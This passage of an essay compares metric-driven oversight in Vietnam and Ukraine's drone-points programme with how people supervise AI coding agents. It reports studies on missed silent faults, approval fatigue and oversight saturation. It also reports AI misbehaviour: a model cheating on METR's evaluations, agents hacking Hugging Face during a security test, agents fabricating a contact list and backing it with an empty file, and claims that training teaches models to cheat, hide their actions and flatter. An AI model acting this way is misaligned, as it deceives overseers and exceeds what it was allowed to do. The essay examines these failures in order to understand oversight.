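A newer estimate of the pace is higher. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed the company's staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. The figure was 1.9 on Anthropic's own index of test results, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

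This does not necessarily contradict what the company reported in August. METR compared Anthropic's pace with its earlier pace, while Anthropic compared it with what the pace would have been without AI. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. That share of the extra 0.9 would mean AI had raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, which is short of doubling. Both numbers are uncertain enough that the true effect could be above or below a doubling.

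The estimate also depended on which models it included. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Outsiders who looked only at public models would have seen less acceleration.

METR raised a more basic doubt, that the acceleration it found might be limited to tasks a computer can grade and might not extend to "messy" ones that are hard to define (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*). Choosing a promising research question is probably a messy task, and it could limit progress no matter how quickly the scores rise.

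In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's speed-up does not carry over to a whole company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

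Readers outside the company can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

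## What people overseeing AI agents check and what they miss

A false or incomplete report does little harm if its reader notices the problem before acting on it. Research on older automated systems, such as those in aircraft, suggests two reasons why readers often don't. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests even when it is wrong. The developer whose agent repaired the online shop shows this bias if she accepts the change simply because the agent recommends it. The other is a lack of situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on in the system she supervises. The developer lacks it if she doesn't know that the agent touched the refund code.

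### Faults that passed the checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people oversee a coding agent. Each of the 36 participants knew at least basic Python and used the agent to write six short functions that a gym might need to run its classes.

In two of the six tasks the agent's code was correct. In another two it had an obvious fault that made automatic checks fail. In the last two it had a silent fault, meaning that the code was wrong but still passed the checks. Participants could not move on until the code passed, and they were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could also read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

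Participants found and fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 cases (39 per cent). The table shows how this rate varied between tasks, and how confident participants were, on a scale of 1 to 5, that their final code met all the requirements.

| What the code had to do | Silent fault | Found and fixed | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
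| List who attended each class | Dropped people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Show each machine's current status | Kept the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Kept the first request listed, not the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate class tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

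The share of faults that participants found ranged from 8 to 75 per cent, but their average confidence varied by no more than 0.67 of a point. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5.

The most likely explanation is that participants based their confidence on evidence that looked much the same in every task. When they finished, the code seemed plausible and the checks had passed, whether or not a silent fault remained. One participant said they had assumed the solution was correct once the tests and checks passed.

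Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Beginners were not correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Why a busy reviewer can miss a fault

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three meanings of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully a person thinks she has checked the work. Behavioural oversight is what an observer can see her do to check it. Effective oversight means she finds and fixes the fault.

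The billing task shows how these can differ. The code was supposed to subtract refunds but ignored them. Suppose a participant reruns the example in the instructions, asks the agent to check its code, and rates her confidence at 5. Her perceived oversight is high and an observer can see her checking, but neither check would necessarily expose the fault. A sensible test with a cancelled charge would also miss it. If she enters a charge of $40 and a refund of $40, the total should be zero, but the faulty code gives $40. Her oversight is effective only if she notices this error and corrects the code.

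Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the example. In 35 cases they tested for a relevant risk and produced evidence that could reveal the fault. In five of these they overlooked what the evidence meant, and in four more they recognised the fault but failed to fix it.

When participants fixed a silent fault, they had spent 62 per cent of the task without typing, compared with 43 per cent when they missed it. Ranking reviewers by keystrokes could therefore have put some of the best ones near the bottom. The pauses probably included reading and thinking, though this can't be confirmed from the logs.

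After the first three tasks, participants saw how their code had performed. The share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. They checked about as often as before but recognised more of the faults. Their average confidence on these tasks fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09, so they had become better at finding faults but no better at judging when they had missed one.

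An obvious failure may also have made people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came right after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

The tasks were short, the researchers had planted the faults, and some participants said they saw no need to check carefully because so little was at stake. People might be more careful with code that handles real payments, but they would also have far more code to read.

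### Shortcuts that experienced developers take

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee agents in their own jobs. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most of the 17 had at least seven years of programming experience.

The users did much of their oversight before the agent wrote any code. Some listed things it must never delete. Many drafted a plan with the agent, corrected it, and divided the work into pieces small enough to test separately. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. Afterwards they compared the new code with the old, ran tests and asked for corrections. After each correction they had to review the code again in case the agent had changed something else.

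How closely developers checked the agent's work depended on the job. One who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

To save time, developers used four shortcuts when they reviewed finished work:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
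- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, summaries or explanations for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject well enough to judge.

The researchers see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody can read everything a fast agent produces. But the shortcuts fail in predictable circumstances. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that when agents departed from a plan, their reports came to resemble the plan more than the work, so a developer who compares the report with the plan could be falsely reassured. The silent faults in *Looks Fine to Me* all passed the tests. If an agent writes both the code and the tests from the same misunderstanding of a refund, the tests will pass.

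The last shortcut makes developers rely on the agent most for the work they are least able to check. One interviewee released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier. The interviewee had read every line and thought they "looked legit", but admitted to being no judge of Go. Another gave two agents the same task and felt safer when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the agents are right, but they can share an error, as could two of the slides McNamara compared in Honolulu.

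The accounts come from a small group of enthusiasts, mostly at one company, and the agents they used are more than a year old. The interviews show which shortcuts exist, but not how common they are or how many faults go unnoticed because of them.

### From approving each action to interrupting

Usage data can show what far more people do, though in less detail. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asked users to approve each action, but they could choose to have all actions approved automatically.

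As people gained experience, they used automatic approval more but also interrupted more often. Blockchain News reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40 per cent by the time users had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users stopped Claude in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with about 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.

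On a favourable reading, experienced users direct their attention better. According to Anthropic's summary, reproduced in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, they tend to let Claude run and intervene only when needed. Someone who has seen an agent open files safely a thousand times has little reason to approve the next one by hand, and can instead watch for changes to the wrong part of the program.

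But the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission. Once she switches to automatic approval, interrupting is the main way to stop the agent, so she may interrupt more without paying closer attention. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, and the figures don't show how often they interrupted at the right moment. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints Anthropic's caution that part of the move to automatic approval may reflect people adjusting the default settings to suit their preference for independence.

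Users approve 97 per cent of requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. One possible reason is that their attention lapses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

A high approval rate does not prove carelessness. If 3 per cent of requests were dangerous and users refused exactly those, they would approve 97 per cent and make no mistakes. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. To tell these two causes apart, someone has to know which requests users should have refused.

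Hyrax reports that human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 commands already known to be dangerous, or 13.6 per cent. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. An automatic filter blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, and its rate stayed steady throughout sessions. These results are much better evidence of lapsed attention than the approval rate, although testers may take less care than people protecting their own files. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because in August 2026 it made the filter the default for many users in place of individual approvals.

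Both readings seem to be partly right. The same users who approve nearly every command reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes, so they evidently still examine some decisions. Checking plans makes sense because one correction can prevent many bad actions, but it protects users only if the agent then follows the plan. The automatic filter doesn't reliably catch departures from the plan, because it looks for harmful commands and an agent may not need any to write code that ignores refunds.

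### One person and many agents

A supervisor with several agents has less time for each. Vorwerck (2026) writes for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production* that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on the repair. Still, as a rough estimate, a supervisor who spent 10.8 minutes on each of 40 such tasks a day would need more than seven hours, even though each task was a single short function.

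*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls this problem "oversight saturation". Reid and colleagues argue that when agents produce work faster than people can review it, reviewers come to trust the work too readily, tire of repeated approvals and stop engaging. They may eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work. The report draws on earlier research about people and automation, and does not measure these effects in people supervising AI agents.

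Richard and colleagues review earlier experiments in which one person supervised several vehicles or robots, and performance declined under time pressure or in cluttered conditions. The time available to intervene was among the best predictors of how well people took over. It is reasonable to expect something similar with AI agents, but the size of the effect could be quite different because supervising coding agents means judging text rather than watching vehicles move.

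Agents that share files can also make an error look better supported than it is. Reid and colleagues describe a mid-2025 experiment in which four agents worked together to organise an event. One of them, running OpenAI's o3 model, referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. When it asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name. The others then treated the file as proof that the list was real and searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A supervisor who checked only whether the agents agreed could have missed the error, because several of them referred to the same list.

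Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". A developer who stops writing code gets less practice at the skills she needs to review it and follows the work less closely, so she is least prepared when something unusual goes wrong. Companies may also train agents on users' approvals. If tired supervisors approve whatever sounds confident, this training could make agents sound even more confident.

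This position paper argues that supervising agents leads people to lose skill, which in turn leads to worse training, but it does not measure that chain. Some of the links have evidence, including the interviews with the 17 developers, but Passi worked on both papers, so they are not independent. One regular AI user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said that his or her coding skills were "getting rusty", but this is a personal impression, not a test of skill.

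Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* almost doubled their success after three tasks and some feedback, which suggests that people can learn. But even with feedback, they remained just as confident when they were wrong, and a supervisor in an ordinary job seldom learns which faults she missed.

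Both Mitchell and colleagues and Reid and colleagues recommend testing supervisors by planting known errors in agents' work and recording how many they catch. This measures the effectiveness of oversight directly, whereas counting approvals or hours of review measures only activity. Mitchell and colleagues warn that Goodhart's law applies to such monitoring too. A supervisor whose pay depended on catching planted errors could learn to recognise those and neglect the rest. Reid and colleagues also suggest limiting how much work each reviewer has to approve, and slowing the agents down when they produce more than that.

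### Whether supervisors go on to set worse goals

These studies are mainly about catching errors and preventing bad actions. They do not test whether poor information leads a supervisor to choose badly when she decides what the agents should do next. *Looks Fine to Me* gave participants a written brief with every requirement, so they had no goals to set. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers put real effort into turning a goal into a plan, but the study did not assess whether the goal was worth pursuing. Anthropic's approval figures show whether users accepted a plan, but not whether they had asked for the right thing.

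Suppose the online shop's developer believes a report that the double charges are fixed, and never learns that refunds on old orders have stopped working. She might then ask her agents to make the checkout faster. They could do this without mistakes, pass every test and report the work honestly. A study that counted errors in the checkout work would find none, even though customers were still waiting for their refunds.

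Anthropic used about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 to study whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. Directing an agent is closer to goal-setting, but a person can do it skilfully on a job that didn't need doing.

A direct test would give two groups of supervisors the same agents and budget. One group would see only work reports and a dashboard, while the other would also read some execution records and talk to customers. After a month, each supervisor would choose the next projects, and judges who didn't know each supervisor's group would compare the choices with what customers needed. If the groups chose equally well, the gaps in agents' reports would matter less for setting goals than for catching errors.

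## Whether the comparison between Vietnam and AI supervision holds

Anyone who compares the supervision of AI agents with the war in Vietnam relies on four premises:

1. Goal-setters, the people who set aims and resources but do not carry out the work, see that work mainly through indicators.
2. The indicators leave out things that goal-setters need to know to choose good goals.
3. Whoever produces the indicators is under pressure to improve them.
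4. Goal-setters then stop looking for other knowledge.

If all four are true, a goal-setter can keep choosing bad goals while her numbers improve, and nothing will prompt her to reconsider. She is much better off if she still talks to customers or occasionally reads an execution record, because she then has a chance of finding out whether her indicators are incomplete and flattering.

### What goal-setters can see for themselves

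Officials in Washington could not watch the war, so they depended heavily on what MACV sent them. But McNamara also read CIA assessments and went to Vietnam often, and in October 1966 he wrote to Johnson about what villagers believed, which nobody had counted. Some of this information had the same weakness as the numbers, because it came from officers who knew what he liked to hear. The premise is true of Vietnam if "mainly" allows for other sources.

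Whether the comparison holds for AI agents depends on who sets their goals. A developer who asks one agent to repair her own online shop can open the site, buy something and request a refund. Nobody at the Pentagon could check a hamlet that way, so comparing the developer to McNamara makes little sense. The comparison suits a manager who follows hundreds of developers and their agents on a dashboard. She could open any execution record but has time to read only a few.

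Even she can pick ten records at random and read them closely, which McNamara could not do. That would give her a rough idea of how far to trust the rest.

### What the indicators leave out

The metrics used in Vietnam had large omissions that mattered. The HES had no place to record whether villagers were loyal to Saigon. Body counts could not show how much loss Hanoi would accept, which the strategy of attrition depended on.

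Every indicator leaves something out, however, and the omission is often harmless. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses when maximising a simplified measure is harmful, with examples such as using test scores to stand for education. To see one factor that affects whether an omission does harm, suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between building new features and testing refunds. Each hour on features is worth one point to customers, each hour on testing is worth two, and the manager's score counts only features.

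If the agent divides its time equally between building features and testing refunds, the score is 5 and the value to customers is 15. If the manager pushes the score up to 10, the agent stops testing and the value falls to 10. But if the agent had been testing refunds for half the time and idle for the other half, it could spend the idle hours on features without testing less. The score would then rise from 0 to 5, and the value to customers from 10 to 15. Leaving refunds out of the score does harm only when raising the score reduces the work done on them.

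The CTXGAP study found good evidence that agents' reports omit things a supervisor would want to know about finished work. It is less clear that the reports omit what she needs to choose the next project. Much of that information, such as whether customers want a faster checkout, was never in the agent's work. But the two kinds of knowledge overlap, as with the developer who never heard about the broken refunds.

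### Pressure to improve the indicators

Officers in Vietnam who reported high body counts improved their chances of promotion. AI agents have no careers, but developers train them by reinforcing whatever behaviour scores well, which can have a similar effect. An officer who padded a count usually knew he was doing it, whereas training can favour a misleading habit without anyone, including the agent, intending to mislead.

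In *What failure looks like* (2019), an early statement of the general problem, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning would increase people's ability to "get what we can measure", at the expense of goals that matter more but are harder to measure. For example, a company can easily train a system to keep people watching videos because it can record every minute they watch, but it has no comparable record of whether their lives are going better.

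Christiano expected people to cope for a while by noticing bad measures, improving them and restricting abuses. As the systems became more complicated, he thought, people would no longer be able to work out the corrections themselves and would have to rely on trial and error, which would also be guided by something easy to measure. He feared a "slow-rolling catastrophe", though he was describing what failure might look like, not claiming it was likely.

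Companies and governments pursued what was easy to measure long before machine learning, and people often noticed the damage and changed course, which is a reason to doubt that catastrophe must follow. But those corrections depended on people who understood the work well enough to see what had gone wrong, and Christiano expected people to lose that ability.

Researchers have since observed the first part of what he described. METR found so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not settle on a score for the model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a computer-security test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report published by METR, found that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by interest in how the test's scorer worked.

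These cases support Christiano's claim that optimisation favours what a scorer can measure. They don't show that people are losing the ability to correct this tendency, since investigators caught the cheating and described it in detail. The failures he worried about most would look fine on every measure people had.

### Acemoglu's argument about training

Daron Acemoglu, who co-wrote the study of Colombia's false positives, makes a similar argument about AI companies in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026). He says the companies relentlessly train models to score well on imperfect measures such as user approval, engagement, completed tasks and benchmark results. He thinks this leads models to cheat, hide what they are doing, give wrong answers confidently and flatter users.

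More speculatively, he suspects that each time companies train a model for a task such as coding or legal work, they may distort how it behaves elsewhere, because the training adjusts the whole model. He calls the result "distorted intelligence" and concedes that nobody can know for sure whether this happens. He recommends simpler measures that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined fields.

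Acemoglu sees no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models would escape human control. The heads of several AI companies disagree, fearing that AI could become both very powerful and severely misaligned. His view also fits badly with that of one of the Hugging Face investigators, who wrote on the website Planned Obsolescence in August, before Acemoglu's article appeared, that the attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last. If the investigator is right, better measures would not be enough to remove the danger.

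The cause of the attack is also unsettled. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to check after such incidents whether they can trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs. Until someone does this for the attack, Acemoglu's explanation is plausible but unproven.

His remedy also needs a qualification, because a simple measure can still be very easy to game. The body count and the count of dead guerrillas that Colombia's army rewarded were both about as simple as a measure can be.

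### Whether goal-setters stop looking

This is the weakest of the four premises. McNamara, supposedly the leading example, doubted the figures and kept asking for other advice. MACV's leaders also had other knowledge in 1967. Their own researchers had produced higher estimates of the enemy's irregular forces, but the leaders kept those estimates out of the official total.

The history better fits a weaker version of the premise, in which the people who set goals still receive knowledge beyond the metrics but give it too little weight. Johnson read that enemy losses were not winning the war and still expanded the bombing. Neglect of this kind is enough to produce bad goals, though politics then deserves more of the blame and the numbers less.

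The evidence about AI agents is thin. Developers rely on plans, passing tests and summaries to save time, and participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were about equally confident whether or not they had missed a fault. But these studies looked at people checking particular pieces of work. None followed a manager for a year to see whether she read fewer records or spoke to fewer customers as her dashboard improved. Users of Claude Code still reject many of its plans, which is some evidence against the premise.

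### Why AI agents are easier to check

A supervisor of AI agents has several advantages over an official in the Vietnam War. Besides reading the complete log and questioning the agent, she can rerun a task from the same starting point, which no commander could do with a battle. If an agent correctly repairs a copy of the shop in 17 of 20 attempts, she learns roughly how reliable it is at that task. Tests are also cheap enough that she can run a thousand purchases and refunds on a copy of the shop, without affecting any customers.

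Repetition matters most for finding causes. More than four decades after the bombing, Dell and Querubin could estimate its effect on hamlets only because a computer had rounded scores arbitrarily. A company can give a new instruction to a randomly chosen half of its agents and compare the results the same week.

Such tests have limits. In a review focused on military command, Richard and colleagues examined 240 documented ways of testing systems and found that AI agents weaken eight assumptions behind them. One is that the system stays the same after the test, but an agent that remembers earlier sessions may behave differently next week even if nobody has announced a change. Agents also choose which sources to consult, so in use they may work from information unlike anything in the test.

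Richard and colleagues conclude that tests cannot currently support broad claims about how AI systems will behave, but could support narrow ones if the methods mature. On that view, a supervisor might one day be able to justify the claim that an agent handles ordinary card refunds correctly, but not that it can run the shop unsupervised.

### Why they are also harder to check

Agents work faster than the units MACV supervised. Advisers graded hamlets once a month, while an agent can finish a task and start another in the time a meeting takes. Richard and colleagues point out that when agents delegate to other agents, less time passes between a failure and its consequences. An agent given a bad goal can therefore do a lot of work before anyone checks it. Speed also makes some mistakes easier to undo. A developer can restore yesterday's code in minutes, though she can't as easily undo a wrong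 payment or a leaked customer list.

Volume is a smaller difference than it seems, because the Army in Vietnam already produced more reports than anyone could analyse. But companies now use other AI systems to read their agents' reports. FaithDetector missed about one in eight unfaithful claims. If a second checker missed one in eight for unrelated reasons, only about one in 64 would get past both. If it runs on the same model and makes the same mistakes, about one in eight would still get through. A supervisor who sees two approvals can't tell whether the checkers share the same mistakes unless she tests them on known errors.

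Commanding a war and supervising AI may also be merging. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options. Commanders who use it will depend on agents for some of their information about a war.

### Ukraine's points system

The complete log is probably the biggest advantage AI supervisors have over MACV. Ukraine's armed forces now count enemy casualties on video, so their war with Russia offers a way to judge how much verification can achieve.

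Under the Army of Drones Bonus programme, also called ePoints, a unit uploads footage of its strikes to DELTA, the Ukrainian military's battlefield information system. Analysts at Brave1, a government agency for defence technology, check each claim and award points. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) reports that a submission needs at least two supporting videos. In one case, the attacking drone filmed a soldier until impact, and a surveillance drone then filmed his body.

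Units spend the points at an online shop, the Brave1 Market, on drones, ground robots and other equipment. Laichter (2026), in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*, reports that units ordered $1 billion of equipment in the market's first year. The ministry also publishes rankings of units by points.

Officials change the value of targets as the war changes. According to BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, a destroyed tank earned 40 points in mid-2025 and a damaged one 20. The current values are secret, but some of the changes are public:

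| When | Change |
|---|---|
| By July 2025 | Points for killing a soldier rose from 2 to 6, and capturing one earned ten times as much as killing him |
| September 2025 | Points for hitting soldiers doubled |
| March 2026 | Units could earn extra points for new ways of using unmanned systems |
| April 2026 | Killing a drone operator earned twice as much as killing an infantryman |
| December 2026 | Shooting down a jet-powered attack drone earned five times as much as an ordinary one |

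Mykhailo Fedorov created the programme as digital minister. In January 2026 he became defence minister and set a goal of 50,000 Russian losses a month. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine aims to inflict up to 50,000 casualties on Russia per month* (2026) also quotes him on the people who run the war: "If people do not demonstrate measurable results, they cannot remain in the system." President Volodymyr Zelensky called 50,000 the "optimal level" because losses would then exceed the reinforcements Russia could send. Officers in Vietnam called this threshold the crossover point.

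### What the points seem to have achieved

Supporters credit the programme with large effects. An article by Simon Shuster reports that it doubled the number of kills by Ukrainian drone units. Some soldiers told the BBC that it motivated exhausted men and replaced lost equipment. Fedorov said in April 2026 that raising the points for soldiers had "paid off", according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (2026).

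The effect of the points is hard to separate from everything else that changed. When the points for soldiers doubled, Russia was sending more small groups of infantry forward and Ukraine was buying far more drones. Soldiers are also easier to see in autumn and winter, when fewer leaves hide them.

The 2026 figures in this table come from two sources. The casualties are from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s drones have inflicted over 300,000 russian casualties* (2026), and the strikes on all kinds of target are from UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck more* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

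| Month | Verified casualties from drones | Verified drone strikes | Casualties per 100 strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 29,572 | 105,800 | 28 |
| March | 33,989 | 157,200 | 22 |
| June | 27,072 | 200,220 | 14 |
| September | 32,739 | 255,930 | 13 |

Strikes rose about 2.4-fold between January and September, while casualties rose by 11 per cent. Crews may have used the extra strikes to destroy more robots, vehicles and supplies. But an official who judged progress by strikes would see much faster progress than one who judged it by casualties.

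### Complaints about the points

A soldier called Dymytro told the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some deliberately attacked vehicles that were already out of action. The videos in both complaints were genuine. The vehicle did explode, but the second strike used up a drone and gained only points.

Al-Majdalani (2026), in *Gamified War in Ukraine*, uses Goodhart's law to make the same criticism. He warns that units may choose targets that earn many points over ones that matter more, and may neglect work that earns less, such as reconnaissance, repair and resupply. He does not measure how often units behave this way.

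Drone commanders reply that orders come first. *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* quotes one who said his unit sometimes had orders to destroy targets worth few points, and another who said the competition stopped whenever the Russians began an offensive. Commanders have an interest in saying this, but the programme differs from the body count in ways that support them. Officials reward captures and the evacuation of wounded comrades as well as kills, and they can change the points within weeks if crews start chasing the wrong targets.

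### What a verified count does not show

Video solves much of the problem of corrupted reports. An officer can't invent 250 bodies if he needs two videos of each one. Some uncertainty remains, since officials put March's casualties at 35,300 in the spring but at 33,989 in October. They may have removed duplicates or narrowed the definition.

A count based on camera footage also leaves out whatever is hidden from the camera. On 13 November, Russian troops attacked under fog towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine’s drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*, reports that the drone forces' count of troops hit fell to 437 that day, from 688 the day before. Someone who read only the count could have thought there was less fighting.

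Even whether Ukraine has reached its target depends on which count is used. The ministry's video-verified count of drone casualties did not reach 34,000 in any full month from January to September. The General Staff, which heads Ukraine's armed forces, publishes a broader estimate of Russians killed, wounded and missing, which is not a count of videos. That estimate was 54,400 for October, and The Kyiv Independent's *'One regiment a day'* (2026) gives 68,104 for November. By that estimate, Ukraine passed its target in both months.

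We also can't tell from either number whether the Russian army is shrinking. Fakti.bg's *Heavy losses for the Russian army* (2026) reports estimates by Ukraine's military intelligence that Russia lost more than 380,000 soldiers, killed or seriously wounded, in the first ten months of the year and recruited about 338,000, a difference of 42,000. But the wounded made up 38 per cent of the losses, and about a fifth of wounded soldiers return to service. That would bring back about 29,000 men, so the army would have shrunk by only about 13,000.

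A different share of wounded would reverse the result. In November, Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces counted 7,354 Russians killed and 12,671 wounded, according to UA.News' *New Record* (2026), so 63 per cent of these casualties were wounded. If that share applied to all the losses, about 48,000 men would have returned and the Russian army would have grown by about 6,000. Neither estimate is reliable, because drones may wound more often than other weapons and some of the wounded die later. As in Vietnam, the crossover point depends on a small difference between large numbers, and most of those numbers do not come from video.

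The General Staff's claim that Russia could not replace its losses was stronger for October alone, when its estimate of 54,400 losses was well above the average of about 34,000 recruits a month. But Russia could respond by mobilising more men, a political decision that drone footage does not record. Franz-Stefan Gady, an analyst quoted by The Washington Post in May, thought Russia was probably losing more men than it recruited but was "not going to run out of manpower".

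The count also leaves out the state of Ukraine's own forces. The army is short of infantry to hold the front line, and a soldier who gave his name as Snake told the BBC that points would not stop people from deserting. In October, a month of record Russian losses by the General Staff's estimate, Ukrainian forces retook only about 10 square kilometres more than they lost. That is still an achievement, since Russia had taken more than 4,300 square kilometres in 2025. But Michael Kofman, a military analyst quoted in The Washington Post, said that "just killing Russian infantry" won't be enough to win the war.

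Ukraine's experience suggests that verification deals with false reports much better than with invalid measures. The same is probably true of AI agents. Even if a perfect log proves that an agent ran every test it claimed to have run, the tests may be the wrong ones.

### The case for measuring

Leaders who lack numbers still have to decide, and they tend to rely on a striking story, whoever has the highest rank, or what suits their own institution. One example is the missile gap of 1960, a claim that McNamara disproved by checking. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that leaders should count less and trust their judgement more.

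Fedorov defends Ukraine's programme on these grounds, telling the BBC that it was first of all about "quality data" and using limited resources more effectively. A ministry that can't compare results has to allocate scarce drones some other way, which might favour a well-connected commander over an effective one. The programme also leaves room for local judgement, because officials in Kyiv decide which targets matter most while each unit chooses the equipment that suits its crews and its part of the front.

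People with first-hand knowledge also get things wrong. General DePuy was close to the fighting in Operation Attleboro and was extremely satisfied with a result that changed little in the villages. District advisers and hamlet chiefs knew the same hamlets but often disagreed about how safe they were. Written accounts like those Connable proposed would preserve more of what such people know, but readers would still need a way to choose between conflicting accounts.

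Numbers can also help junior people challenge senior ones. In 1967 Sam Adams had numbers from captured documents, so the generals had to find a reason to leave people out of the count of enemy forces. His opinion alone would have carried little weight against theirs.
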